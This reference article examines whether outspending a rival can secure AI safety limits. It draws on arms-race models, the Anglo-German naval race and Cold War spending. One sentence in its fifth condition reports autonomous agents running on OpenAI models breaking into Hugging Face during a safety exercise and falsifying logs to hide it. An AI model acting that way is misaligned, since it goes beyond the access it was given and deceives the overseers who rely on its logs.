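# Economic pressure and competitive investment as ways to secure safety limits in AI arms races

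## What the lever is and what has to be true for it to work

In an arms race, states build up weapons largely because their rivals do. One proposed way out is for the richer state to spend so much, or threaten so convincingly to do so, that its rival would rather agree to limits than keep racing. The idea comes from nuclear strategy, and some strategists now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI). In an AI race, the money goes into chips, data centres, electricity and researchers, and an agreement would restrict how states and companies develop or use the technology.

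Donald Trump stated the idea plainly in October 2018, as he prepared to take the United States out of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, a 1987 agreement with Moscow that banned a class of land-based missiles. When a reporter asked whether he would build up the American arsenal, Trump said he would "until they come to their senses", adding that "we have more money than anybody else, by far" (Trump, 2018, *Remarks in an Exchange With Reporters Prior to Departure for Houston, Texas*). He said everyone would then stop building up their arsenals, and later reduce them. He aimed the threat at Russia, at China (which had never joined the treaty) and at anybody else who wanted to compete. *Trump Is Blundering Into a New Arms Race With Russia* (Bershidsky, 2018) likens this to Ronald Reagan's claim in his memoir that America "could outspend them forever", meaning the Soviet Union.

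Marshall Billingslea gave a fuller version in a conversation at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, published as Morrison (2020), *Special Presidential Envoy Marshall Billingslea on the Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. Trump appointed him arms control envoy in 2020, after he had spent three years running financial pressure campaigns at the Treasury. Billingslea wanted a verifiable three-way agreement with Russia and China. He said that if he could not get one, the United States knew how to "spend the adversary into oblivion", but would much rather avoid the expense.

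### Races and the interest in stopping them

Competitors can end up in a race that none of them wants. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives a standard explanation, the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping. A navy that size could also cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies, whether or not Britain planned to, and when Germany built its own fleet, Britain saw it as a threat.

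The prisoner's dilemma describes a similar problem, shown here as a table. Two countries each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to hold back or build. Each cell gives Country A's ranking of that outcome, then Country B's, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst).

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |
| **A builds** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

A does better by building whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets its first choice instead of its second, and if B builds, A gets its third instead of its fourth. B reasons the same way, so both build and get their third choice, although both would have got their second by holding back. Jervis contrasts this with the stag hunt, a game in which joint restraint is everyone's first choice and the only obstacle is the fear that another player won't hold back. He adds that the prisoner's dilemma comes to resemble the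 stag hunt if the players face it repeatedly with no known end.

Officials have drawn up such lists. Jervis reprints one, a British army memorandum of 1903 on railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built a line to Seistan, it would gain a defensive advantage at considerable cost. If only Russia built one, Russia would gain an offensive advantage. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a lot of money for no gain. The memorandum recommended building. Jervis points out that it never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

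Arms control is an attempt to reach that missing case, or something near it. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin wrote its most widely used definition in 1961, which Michael Krepon reprints in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009). They start from the interests that military rivals share in avoiding a war neither wants, limiting its violence if it comes, and holding down the costs and risks of the competition. The spending argument concerns those costs. The encyclopedia article *Arms Control and Arms Race* notes that money a state doesn't spend on one kind of weapon can go to other forms of security or to welfare. Economic strain is the cost of staying in a race, measured against what else the money, chips, power and people could do. States can show restraint without a treaty, and *Arms Races and Cooperation*, in the journal *World Politics*, lists tacit bargaining and unilateral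 action alongside negotiation as ways to slow a race.

For AI, the counterpart of a missile limit is a safety limit, a restriction on developing or using AI that aims to lower the risk of catastrophe. It could be a cap on training compute (the total amount of calculation used to produce a model), a pause in building more capable systems, or a ban on particular uses, such as letting AI systems design their successors without human control. The United States and China have agreed to no such limit. After their summit in late September 2026, they announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which is due to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). They also plan a channel for warning each other of dangerous incidents, which restricts neither country. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official cited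 in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks this may be close to the most the two countries can agree to, given their present relations.

### Outspending, threatening, denying and offering

Jervis lists several changes that make mutual restraint more likely: a larger gain when both sides hold back, a smaller loss for a side that holds back alone, a smaller gain from cheating, a larger loss when both sides race, and a stronger expectation that the other side will cooperate. The various policies commonly called "pressure" act on different items in this list.

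Outspending a rival raises the cost of a race between the two sides. Reagan's military build-up is the usual example. Bershidsky, using figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports that American defence spending rose from $402.5 billion in 1980 to $615.6 billion in 1986 in constant 2016 dollars, an increase of about 53 percent. Part of the money went to the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against missiles.

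A threat to build changes how much the rival expects racing to cost, before the leader has spent most of the money. It depends on a spending commitment, which is an announced or funded plan that rivals expect to go ahead unless something changes. A programme is a bargaining chip if its owner builds or threatens it at least partly to trade it away for limits on the rival. Tim Morrison, interviewing the envoy Billingslea in 2020, said that if Congress cancelled a new missile, Billingslea would have one thing fewer to trade for real reductions. Billingslea agreed that cuts would be counterproductive. No three-way agreement between the United States, Russia and China followed, and in December 2025 Billingslea testified to the Senate about the nuclear build-up in both Russia and China (Billingslea 2025, *Arms Race 2.0*). The episode is a poor test of outspending, since Billingslea said in 2020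 that the United States was modernising its forces without significantly increasing their number.

Denial means keeping inputs from a rival, as the United States does with its export controls on advanced AI chips for China. It differs from outspending, which strains the rival's economy but leaves it able to buy what it needs. A rival that cannot buy those inputs has a strong reason to build its own supply. The two are easy to confuse because both make the rival's task harder. A policy of "maximum pressure" on China would combine them, so if China then agreed to negotiate, it would be hard to tell whether denial or outspending was the reason.

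An inducement is a benefit offered in return for accepting limits. It makes agreeing more attractive instead of making refusal worse. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw on nuclear history, describes one such scheme, "Chips for Peace", which Cullen O'Keefe modelled on President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace". Participating states would regulate the most advanced AI at home and share its benefits broadly. They would also withhold essential inputs from states that stayed out, so the scheme combines inducement with denial. Billingslea offered few inducements. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia to Meet on Arms Control* noted that he did not say what the United States might offer in return for new limits. He did offer China the status of negotiating alongside the first-rank nuclear powers. He foresaw talks on missile defence, which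 Russia had frequently raised, but no limits on it.

### Who is competing, and over what

The United States and China lead in AI, but companies build most of the systems, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. "Leader" and "follower" can therefore refer to states or companies, and the leader is whichever is ahead in AI capability. Only governments can sign treaties, but companies own most of the data centres. Companies can still exchange pledges with their competitors.

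Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that companies and politicians use warnings about losing the AI race to get rid of safety rules, a bargain he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". He quotes, for example, OpenAI's warning to the American government that the Chinese Communist Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030".

Many scholars object to calling AI competition an arms race. Hatz finds that they tend to agree that the competition as a whole does not qualify, primarily because AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. Some call it a "technology race" that may include an arms race in military applications. Abiri cites six works that challenge the arms-race narrative, including articles by Peter Asaro and Paul Scharre.

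AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that affect how spending could work as pressure. Unlike a missile, a data centre can earn income. If it costs 100 and brings in 80 from customers, the net burden on its owner is 20, and if it brings in 120 there is no burden. Outspending a rival therefore strains it only to the extent that the rival's own AI investment loses money. Income also makes stopping less attractive, since a leader that accepts a limit may give up profits as well as strategic advantage. Hatz's review lists other differences: AI is digital and hard to detect, private organisations do much of the research, experts disagree about the risks, and development is fast and uncertain.

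The leader's advances also diffuse to the follower through publication, imitation, hiring, copying of model outputs or theft. A follower that receives advances cheaply does not have to match the spending that produced them. Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, a measurement from 2025 or earlier. McGuire, writing more recently, judges that the United States is still ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

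Those who keep the nuclear comparison can reply that the argument about spending requires only that each side stands to lose from the other's advance and that at least one struggles to bear the cost of keeping up, whether or not a weapon is involved.

### The five conditions

An agreement is possible only if there are terms that both sides prefer to continuing the race. The set of such terms is called the bargaining range, and it may be empty. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. One study in Hatz's review concludes that the Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. The argument for competitive investment is that the leader can create or widen the bargaining range by making the race worse for the follower. Five things have to be true for this to produce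 safety limits on AI.

1. The rival must keep matching the leader, and the cost must hurt the people who decide. Jervis gives the favourable case: when a state has pressing needs at home, arms cost it more in lost opportunities, so it gains less by exploiting others and suffers more from a race. Where an industry or a military values the arms for their own sake, restraint becomes harder. A rival may also find a cheap way to stay dangerous. Bershidsky calculated in 2018 that the United States had outspent Russia on defence by an average factor of 17 since 1992, yet Russia kept approximate nuclear parity on a military budget of about 4 percent of its economy.

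2. The leader would really go on building without an agreement, and would really stop with one. The two halves pull against each other. A programme that is plainly worth having for its own sake makes the threat believable and the promise doubtful; a programme that exists only as a bargaining chip does the opposite. Wealth adds to the difficulty. A state that can easily afford a breakdown of cooperation, Jervis observes, leaves others "few hostages for its good behavior", and they may arm further for that reason.

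3. The leader's extra investment must make the rival give way, and not drive it to take more risk. A follower that falls behind can seek terms. It can also skip safety tests, release systems early or steal what it cannot afford to develop. Much depends on how it pictures defeat. Jervis quotes advocates of a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb who held that if the Russians got it first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". People who believe that will put up with a great deal of economic strain.

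4. The limits must be verifiable at a price both sides will pay. A limit is verifiable if the other side can find out in time, and at bearable cost, whether its partner is keeping it. The fear is of a breakout, a secret advance beyond the agreed limits, made to gain a lead before the other side can answer. How much checking is enough depends on the response window, the time a country has to discover a breakout and act before it has lost its position. States that can afford to be cheated for a while, in Jervis's account, can trust more easily and wait for clear evidence. Checking also carries dangers of its own, such as exposing secrets to a rival. Donald Brennan, whom Krepon quotes, held in 1961 that arms control should reduce existing hazards by more than the risk that the control measures introduce.

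5. No accident or attack may come first. Economic strain takes time to build up, and development continues in the meantime. VOA, citing Reuters, describes how nearly 700 autonomous agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. A rival may also refuse to wait. Hatz summarises a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states deter each other from reaching for dominance by being able to attack critical AI infrastructure. A follower with that ability could strike the leader's data centres before the cost of matching them had brought it to any table.

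## When the cost of racing makes a rival want an agreement

Economic strain can slow a rival's building without any agreement, and it can also make the rival prefer an agreement to continuing the race. The oldest mathematical account of arms races covers only the first effect. Finding out when strain leads to an agreement requires comparing what each side expects from the race with what it expects from a deal.

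### Richardson's equations

In 1919 Lewis Richardson described an arms competition with a pair of equations, one of the first formal models in political science, according to Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*. Let x be the leader's level of arms and y the follower's:

dx/dt = ay − mx + g

dy/dt = bx − ny + h

The left side of the first equation is the speed at which the leader's arms grow. The leader builds in reaction to the follower's arms (ay). It would also build even if the follower had no arms, out of what Richardson called grievance (g). Cost slows this growth more strongly the more arms the leader has (mx), an effect Richardson called fatigue. *The impact of hostility on the stability of an arms race model* describes the fatigue constants as "internal brakes". The follower's equation works the same way, with b for reaction, n for fatigue and h for grievance.

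If a and b are 0.5 and the other four constants are 1, arms stop growing when x = 0.5y + 1 and y = 0.5x + 1, so both sides settle at 2. They settle only because fatigue outweighs reaction (mn is greater than ab). If reaction outweighed fatigue, both levels would rise without end. Richardson identified this outcome with war, as Arlt explains in *Arms Races and the Onset of War* (2018).

| | Leader's level | Follower's level |
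|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 2 |
| Leader's own drive g rises to 2 | 3.33 | 2.67 |
| Follower's fatigue n rises to 2 | 1.43 | 0.86 |
| Both changes together | 2.57 | 1.14 |

Outspending is supposed to raise both the leader's drive and the follower's fatigue, which have opposite effects on the level of arms. With the leader's drive at 2, the follower's arms fall below their old level only if its fatigue rises above 1.25, and the two sides' combined arms fall below the old total of 4 only if it rises above 1.75. The leader's arms never fall below 2, however high the follower's fatigue. This matters for AI because the leader could be the one that builds the dangerous system.

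Outspending the follower may not raise its fatigue. A follower that reacts to a bigger rival builds and spends more, but n measures how much each unit of arms slows further building. That coefficient rises if lenders or taxpayers refuse to keep funding the build-up, or if the leader's purchases drive up the price of scarce inputs. Otherwise the leader has only raised g, and both sides end up with more arms than before, as critics of military build-ups usually predict.

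Keith Payne, a former American defence official, rejects the prediction. *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (Payne, 2021) introduces a study by his institute which concludes that American programmes did not drive Soviet ones. Speaking at the same event, his colleague David Trachtenberg cited a 1972 RAND study in which Andrew Marshall found no clear cycle of action and reaction. Trachtenberg also quoted Harold Brown, a former defence secretary: "When we build, they build; when we cut, they build."

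If Brown was right, b is close to zero. With b at exactly zero, the follower in the example settles at 1 whatever the leader does. A build-up then provokes no response, as Payne argues, but it also puts no extra burden on the rival, because the rival isn't trying to match it. The evidence Payne uses against American restraint therefore also counts against outspending, unless the leader can raise the rival's costs without relying on the rival to react.

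As Fearon points out, the states in Richardson's model also react automatically and cannot choose to attack. They cannot choose to sign a treaty either, so they have not agreed to the level at which their arms settle.

### Giving states a choice

In Fearon's 2011 model, two states choose in each period whether to build a unit of arms and then whether to attack. Arms accumulate from one period to the next, unlike in an earlier model by Robert Powell (1993). An attack succeeds if the attacker has at least a fixed multiple of the defender's arms. If the multiple is three, each state builds one unit and stops, because a state that secretly built one more would have only a two-to-one advantage. If the multiple is two, each builds two units. If equal forces are enough to win, both states keep building forever.

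These states stop building because a breakout would no longer gain them anything, not because they are exhausted. The cost of building matters at the start, because if reaching the safe level would be too expensive, the states fight immediately to avoid paying for the race.

Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, argues that states can cooperate by limiting their arms, but only within a "war constraint" that neither state finds it worthwhile to attack. Arming to deter a rival makes the status quo less valuable to a state, because it has to keep paying for the arms. Economic strain can therefore make an attack more attractive as well as a treaty. The effect depends on the technology, sometimes in unintuitive ways. Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, extends the model and argues that under certain conditions a greater advantage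 for the attacker leads to better outcomes.

### Where the bargaining range comes from

The idea of a bargaining range owes much to Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Fearon asked why states ever fight, given that war is costly and risky for both sides. He reasons, in a passage reproduced on Wikisum, an archive of students' notes, that rational states should have incentives to find a settlement they all prefer to the gamble of war. According to Arlt, this requires that there is some true probability that one side would win, that the states don't enjoy risk for its own sake, and that they can divide whatever they are fighting over.

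The same reasoning applies to a race. The illustration that follows is this reference's own, and its numbers describe no real competition. A leader and a follower race for a prize worth V = 100. The follower wins with chance p. Racing costs the follower c and the leader c′. With chance d the race destroys the prize, for example through an accident that leaves nothing worth having. If they race, they can expect:

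- follower: p(1 − d)V − c
- leader: (1 − p)(1 − d)V − c′

They could instead agree to stop and divide the prize, with a share s going to the follower. Each then has to check on the other and put up with being checked, which costs the follower k and the leader k′, including any secrets that inspection gives away. Under the agreement they get:

- follower: sV − k
- leader: (1 − s)V − k′

The follower prefers the agreement if its share is at least p(1 − d) + (k − c)/V. The leader prefers it if the follower's share is at most 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d) + (c′ − k′)/V. A bargaining range exists if the follower's minimum is no higher than the leader's maximum. Setting one against the other and rearranging, p cancels out, which leaves:

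dV + c + c′ ≥ k + k′

The left side of the condition is what the two rivals together lose by racing, which is the expected damage to the prize plus both rivals' costs. The right side is what they lose by checking on each other. Whether a deal is possible depends on the joint cost and danger of racing. A lead is not part of the condition and changes only the terms of the deal.

In each of the three races in the table, verification costs each side 15, so an agreement is worth a combined 70 to them.

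| Race | p | c and c′ | d | Value of racing to follower | Value of racing to leader | Least share follower accepts | Largest share leader gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 0.30 | 10 each | 0 | 20 | 60 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Expensive | 0.25 | 20 each | 0 | 5 | 55 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Cheap but dangerous | 0.30 | 10 each | 0.15 | 15.5 | 49.5 | 0.305 | 0.355 |

In the cheap race, the two sides would not reach a deal, because they would spend 30 on verification to save 20 on racing. A bigger lead wouldn't make a deal possible. If the follower's chance of winning fell to 0.10 and costs stayed the same, it would need a share of at least 0.15, but the leader would offer at most 0.05.

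In the expensive race, the leader has spent more, or credibly threatened to, and the follower has tried to keep up. Both would now accept a deal that gives the follower a share between 0.20 and 0.30. This supports the central claim for outspending, that raising the cost of a race can make a deal possible where none was before. But the leader gains little. The follower is worse off than in the cheap race on any of these terms, since it ends up with at most 15 instead of 20. The leader gets more than its old 60 only if the follower's share is below 0.25 and the extra spending was only threatened. If the leader has already spent the additional 10 when they sign, it ends up with at most 55.

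Neither side spends more in the dangerous race than in the cheap one, but the risk of losing the prize is enough to create a range of acceptable divisions, from 0.305 to 0.355. A risk of 10 percent would have been just enough. Cheaper verification would also work. If checking cost each side 10 instead of 15, the cheap race would have exactly one acceptable division, at 0.30. Opponents of economic pressure could therefore try to persuade both sides that the danger is real and make inspection less costly. This approach depends on both sides believing in the danger, and a leader that thinks it can manage the risk alone will estimate d as close to zero.

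Outspending a follower may also raise d if the strain leads it to skip precautions. That would widen the bargaining range too, but both sides would face the added danger until they signed an agreement.

### Why a deal can fail even when there is one

A bargaining range does not guarantee an agreement. Arlt gives Fearon's three explanations for why bargains fail: states have private information and reasons to misrepresent it, they can't commit to keeping a deal, or they can't divide what they want.

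Private information matters most for a strategy based on strain, because neither side knows how much the other can bear. In the expensive race, suppose the leader puts the follower's chance of winning at 0.25 but the follower thinks it is 0.40. The follower now demands a share of 0.35, but the leader still gives no more than 0.30, so they cannot reach a deal. The same happens whenever the follower's estimate exceeds the leader's by more than ten percentage points.

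Hawks argue that racing itself shows whether a state can sustain the spending. Kydd's 2000 article *Arms Races and Arms Control* models a race between two states with a conflict of interest and uncertainty about whether at least one of them could bear the strain of higher spending. In the model, racing can reduce that uncertainty and with it the risk of war. This is a better argument for competitive investment than simply exhausting the rival, because the follower learns from the leader's spending what it would not have believed from a speech. But the model also supports the conclusion that arms control is hardest to achieve when states need it most.

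The richer side has its own reason to delay. In his 1998 article *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon describes bargaining over the terms of cooperation as a contest over who can hold out longer. According to Wikisum's summary, the less a state loses by going without an agreement, the longer it waits for better terms. States don't know which of them would lose less, so both wait. A leading state that can easily afford the race may turn down terms that would have given it the safety limits it wanted.

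### When the follower gives up

Economic strain can also be too great to lead to a treaty. Suppose the follower has a 0.2 chance of winning a prize worth 100, and racing costs it 25. If nothing endangers the prize, racing is worth 20 − 25 = −5, so the follower does better by dropping out, which is worth 0.

Once the leader sees this, it has little reason to sign. If the follower leaves, the leader can keep the whole prize, and the follower's costs no longer count in favour of a deal. The condition for a deal becomes dV + c′ ≥ k + k′. If d is zero and verification costs each side 15, the leader would want a treaty only if racing without a competitor cost it at least 30. A leader that wants a rival to accept limits therefore has to keep the rival under pressure without making it quit.

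A follower's withdrawal is a poor result for safety, though it would satisfy a leader interested only in winning. The leader accepts no restriction, nobody gains a right to inspect anything, and the follower can come back when its finances improve or the technology gets cheaper. The follower may also spend the money it saves on another form of competition. All of this more or less happened in the naval race between Britain and Germany.

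### Britain and Germany before 1914

Germany began its naval race with Britain, a richer rival, as the weaker side at sea. The Navy Bills of 1898 and 1900 laid out a battle fleet that was to reach two-thirds of British strength in capital ships, the largest warships. 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015) describes how Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, the architect of the programme, intended the fleet to pressure Britain into accepting Germany as an equal global empire.

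His reasoning was the "risk theory", which Samuel Huntington, a political scientist at Harvard, explains and criticises in *Arms Races* (1958). Under this theory, Germany's fleet could be smaller than Britain's, as long as fighting it would leave Britain too weak to face France and Russia. Huntington found two mistakes in this. A smaller German fleet was unlikely to do serious damage to a larger British one. The German programme also drove Britain towards France and Russia, the powers that were supposed to take advantage of its weakness, and so created a coalition against Germany.

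The British had also misjudged what Germany could afford. Tirpitz (1920) recalls in *England and the German Fleet* that they did not take his programme seriously at first because they were convinced that Germany's limited budget would never pay for a first-class fleet. Tirpitz had good reason to exaggerate his achievement, but Germany did build Europe's second-largest navy on that budget. A competitor under financial strain can keep racing for a long time if its leaders care enough.

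The race was in the open from 1906, when Germany's Navy Bill moved it to building three large ships a year. It moved to four in 1908. After a public scare in 1909, Britain responded with a massive building programme, and its Liberal government raised taxes in the "People's Budget", which caused a constitutional crisis. 1914-1918-online takes the budget as evidence that Britain could raise whatever money the race required. In Kydd's terms, the budget settled much of the uncertainty about which side could sustain the spending. Domestic politics made it increasingly hard for Germany to raise new revenue. Maurer (2014), a historian at the US Naval War College, reports that Britain launched 29 capital ships and Germany 17 between 1908 and 1912. The German naval budget practically doubled over the period, while the British one grew by a little over 40 percent.

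The leader was richer, the follower was under strain, and officials on both sides wanted to save money. If outspending a rival leads to agreements, it should have done so here.

In February 1912 Richard Haldane, the British war minister, went to Berlin to seek terms. Mental Floss' *World War I Centennial Haldane Mission* reports that the German government presented a new navy bill the day before he arrived. According to Military Wiki, Germany offered to accept British naval superiority if Britain promised to stay neutral in any war in which Germany could not be called the aggressor. Britain would have had to give up its freedom to help France in exchange for naval limits. The talks failed, and according to 1914-1918-online, they never had a chance, since neither side would accept an agreement to its disadvantage.

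Winston Churchill, who became First Lord of the Admiralty (the minister for the navy) in October 1911, combined the pressure with an offer. He wrote that nothing would "more surely dishearten Germany" than proof that its efforts left it further behind. In March 1912 he told Parliament that Britain would start two capital ships for each one that Germany added to its programme. If Germany instead took a "holiday" and dropped the three ships it planned for 1913, Britain would drop five. In October 1913 he estimated that a further version of the offer, in which Britain would cancel four ships and Germany two, would save Britain £12 million over three years and Germany £6 million.

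Germany refused every time. The Kaiser sent word that such an arrangement was possible only between allies. In February 1914, Tirpitz told a parliamentary committee that the government would reject the plan even if Britain formally proposed it.

Maurer's account suggests that the strain did not work because it fell on people who could not make the decision. The treasury secretary, Adolf Wermuth, resigned in 1912 over higher naval spending, and his successor opposed it just as firmly. Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg wanted to use battleships as bargaining chips for better relations with Britain. The Social Democrats, who opposed naval increases, had just become the largest party in parliament. Tirpitz himself worried in 1913 that the demands on the taxpayer would "pave the way for Churchill's plans". But the Kaiser backed Tirpitz, and both of them saw the fleet itself as the goal.

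Churchill's offers may also have made things worse. The Germans suspected a trick to freeze the British lead, and Huntington thinks they read such offers correctly. He observes that states that are ahead commonly propose to stop the race when it suits them. Historians still disagree about how serious Churchill was. 1914-1918-online calls the later talk of naval holidays strictly propagandistic. Maurer believes Churchill meant it, though he also shows that Churchill expected no agreement and hoped to use a German refusal against opponents of naval spending at home.

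Still, the race slowed. Huntington writes that relations improved after 1912 and that even Tirpitz accepted a ratio of 16 British capital ships to 10 German ones. No treaty fixed that ratio, and Langhorne (1971) agrees that neither Haldane's visit nor later cooperation between the two governments changed their fundamental positions on the naval question. When war broke out, Britain had 45 modern battleships and battle cruisers built or under construction. Germany had 26, or 58 percent of the British number, which was less than the two-thirds Tirpitz had planned.

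British outbuilding was only one cause of Germany's withdrawal from the naval race. In 1911 the German government realised that its army was weaker than the combined forces of France and Russia, and it moved money and manpower back to the army. This made the economic strain of the fleet much heavier. Britain, though richer, might have waited much longer if Germany had had no enemies on land. The withdrawal was also not wholehearted, as the Kaiser was still asking for more warships in the spring of 1914.

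Britain won the naval race, but Germany had not accepted any limit and was rapidly enlarging its army. 1914-1918-online argues that losing the race fed a panic among German elites about their country's place as a world power, and that this panic was a necessary condition for the risks they took in July 1914. It does not hold the naval race responsible for the decision to go to war.

### How other races ended

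Huntington says an arms race can end in war, in a formal or informal agreement to stop, or in victory for one side, after which the other gives up. The Federation of American Scientists reprinted his essay in 1987 with a table of the twelve races since 1840 that had ended by then. Its editors counted five that ended in war, three that ended in arms control, and four, including the Anglo-German race, that petered out. The races that ended in war lasted about five years on average, those that ended in arms control about eleven, and those that petered out twenty.

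Twelve cases is a small sample, and classifying them involves some judgement. The averages also don't show that long races are safer, because a race that leads to war early cannot become long. But giving up is a common ending among these cases. France abandoned its naval challenge to Britain in the 1860s once Britain showed that it could and would keep a lead of three to two. Rivals may not even discuss a treaty. *To Arms Control or Not (2010)* examines a nineteenth-century Anglo-French naval competition with no arms diplomacy at all.

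Huntington thinks saving money was the most powerful motive for limiting arms before weapons made utter annihilation possible. But he concludes that rising costs lead to an agreement only if they weigh about equally on both sides, because a state that can easily afford the race normally rejects a weaker rival's attempts to stop it. This conclusion is awkward for advocates of outspending a rival. In 1899, for example, Russia's financial troubles led the Tsar to sponsor the first Hague peace conference, but the Kaiser was scornful, and a German delegate told the conference that his people were not crushed by taxes.

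Argentina and Chile fit the other half of the claim. They had been building up their armies and navies against each other since 1892 over a disputed border, and both were neglecting public works to pay for them. In 1899 their presidents agreed to restrict further spending. The border dispute resumed two years later, and both countries started arming again until money ran short. In August 1901 Chile's president told the American minister that the burden was "abnormal and beyond her capacity". The next year the two countries limited their navies and sent the remaining border questions to arbitration.

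The bargaining condition above contains no such requirement. It adds the two sides' costs together, so a very heavy burden on one side should make up for a light one on the other. Huntington's observation makes sense once withdrawal is possible, because when the weaker side is close to giving up, the stronger side has only its own costs and fears as reasons to sign a treaty. Better terms could still persuade the stronger side. Huntington also allows for compensation in the opposite direction, saying that a state that retreats further from its goals than its rival must be compensated on other disputed matters. Germany wanted British neutrality in return for an agreement, and Britain refused.

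How well outspending works also depends on what the money buys. Huntington argues that the side with more resources and determination builds a lead it rarely loses in a race for numbers, but that each invention restarts the competition in a race for new technology. Britain had 63 older battleships to Germany's 26 when it introduced the much more powerful *Dreadnought*. The new ship devalued Britain's fleet more than Germany's, and by 1908 Britain had authorised only twelve of the new type to Germany's nine. Huntington still thinks Britain was right to go first, since other navies were about to build such ships anyway. Britain then used its shipyards to win the new race too.

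He adds that technological races don't normally raise military budgets, because states pay for new weapons by giving up old ones. British naval spending fell in the five years after 1903–04, as the *Dreadnought* came in. AI combines both kinds of race. The side that can buy more data centres and chips has an advantage, but a cheaper way of training models can erase part of that lead, so a follower that expects such a method has a reason to keep racing.

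## Did American spending bring the Soviet Union to arms control?

Advocates of economic pressure cite the end of the Cold War more often than any other case. In the popular version, Ronald Reagan spent so heavily on weapons that the Soviet Union could not keep up, and its new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had to seek arms control. This story depends on three claims. There is good evidence for the first, that military spending strained the Soviet economy. There is much less for the second, that American spending caused the strain or made it worse. Historians still disagree about the third, that the strain led Moscow to accept verifiable limits.

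### What the Reagan administration wanted

In the summer of 1982 Reagan approved the terms of a review of policy towards the Soviet Union. The resulting *Study Prepared by an Ad Hoc Interagency Group on U.S.-Soviet Relations* assessed how vulnerable the Soviet system was to outside leverage. Richard Pipes, a historian on the National Security Council staff, drafted the directive that followed, according to the State Department.

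The White House's *U.S. Relations with the USSR* (1983), or NSDD-75, set three aims for American policy: to resist Soviet expansion, to encourage political and economic change inside the Soviet Union, and to negotiate on the basis of strict reciprocity.

The directive treats Soviet economic strain mainly as something the United States should not relieve. Trade policy had to avoid "unduly easing the burden of Soviet resource allocation decisions", because easier choices would weaken the pressure on Soviet leaders to change their system. In practice, this meant tighter controls on technology exports, stricter terms for government-backed loans and a limit on Western purchases of Soviet gas. These measures mostly withheld resources from the Soviet Union, and none required the United States to build weapons.

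In the directive, the White House described steady growth in defence spending as the most important way to convey American resolve, and it wanted forces strong enough that Soviet leaders would never expect to gain from a war. Nothing in the directive proposes building weapons to exhaust the Soviet Union as it tried to match them, and the text acknowledges that American resources fell short of what the strategy required. The directive calls for "balanced, significant, and verifiable reductions" in arms, but it also requires every American proposal to fit the weapons programmes already planned, which left little room to offer cuts to those programmes in negotiations.

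Some of Reagan's officials had no interest in a deal. Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* quotes Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, dismissing the idea that the two countries could make the world safer by writing their differences into treaties and relying on compliance.

Andrew Marshall, who wrote the 1972 RAND study on action and reaction and ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, came closer to making strain a goal. He argued for what officials later called competitive strategies, in which the United States would pick programmes that suited its own strengths and were expensive for the Soviet Union to counter. Bombers are the usual example, since they kept the Soviet Union spending on air defences around an enormous border. The strategy was meant to steer Soviet money into less threatening weapons, and it could work without any agreement.

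In March 1983 Reagan announced the research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", which he presented as a way to destroy Soviet missiles before they reached American soil. The White House's *Strategic Defense Initiative* (1984), the directive that set up the programme, begins with the factors that might destabilise nuclear deterrence in the next generation.

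In his book *Victory*, Peter Schweizer claims that a deliberate plan hastened the Soviet collapse. According to The Moscow Times' *Did Reagan Plot the End of The Cold War?*, he relies mainly on interviews with Reagan's national security staff and describes a plan that included driving down the world oil price in 1985 and sabotaging pipelines. If he is right, those measures would have hurt the Soviet economy regardless of how much the Pentagon spent.

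### How heavy the Soviet burden was

Estimates of Soviet military spending differ widely, partly because the Soviet government published false figures. *Soviet defense spending* (Firth and Noren, 1998) is a book-length history of the CIA's estimates, and Noren gives the main results in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*. The table combines his figures with others from the CIA, the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows* and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Embattled Soviet Economy*.

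| Who made the estimate | Period | Share of Soviet output |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, before its 1976 revision | Early 1970s | Under 8% |
| CIA, after its 1976 revision | Early 1970s | 11–13% |
| CIA | 1983 | About 14% |
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency, 1986 | Early 1980s | 15–17% |
| CIA series reported by Noren | 1960–1990 | 14–16% |
| Soviet defence minister, March 1989 | Late 1980s | 3% |
| Gorbachev, May 1989 | Late 1980s | 9% |

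When the CIA raised its estimate of Soviet military spending in 1976, about 90 percent of the increase came from better information on Soviet prices and costs. The forces were roughly the size the agency had thought, but maintaining them took up much more of the Soviet economy.

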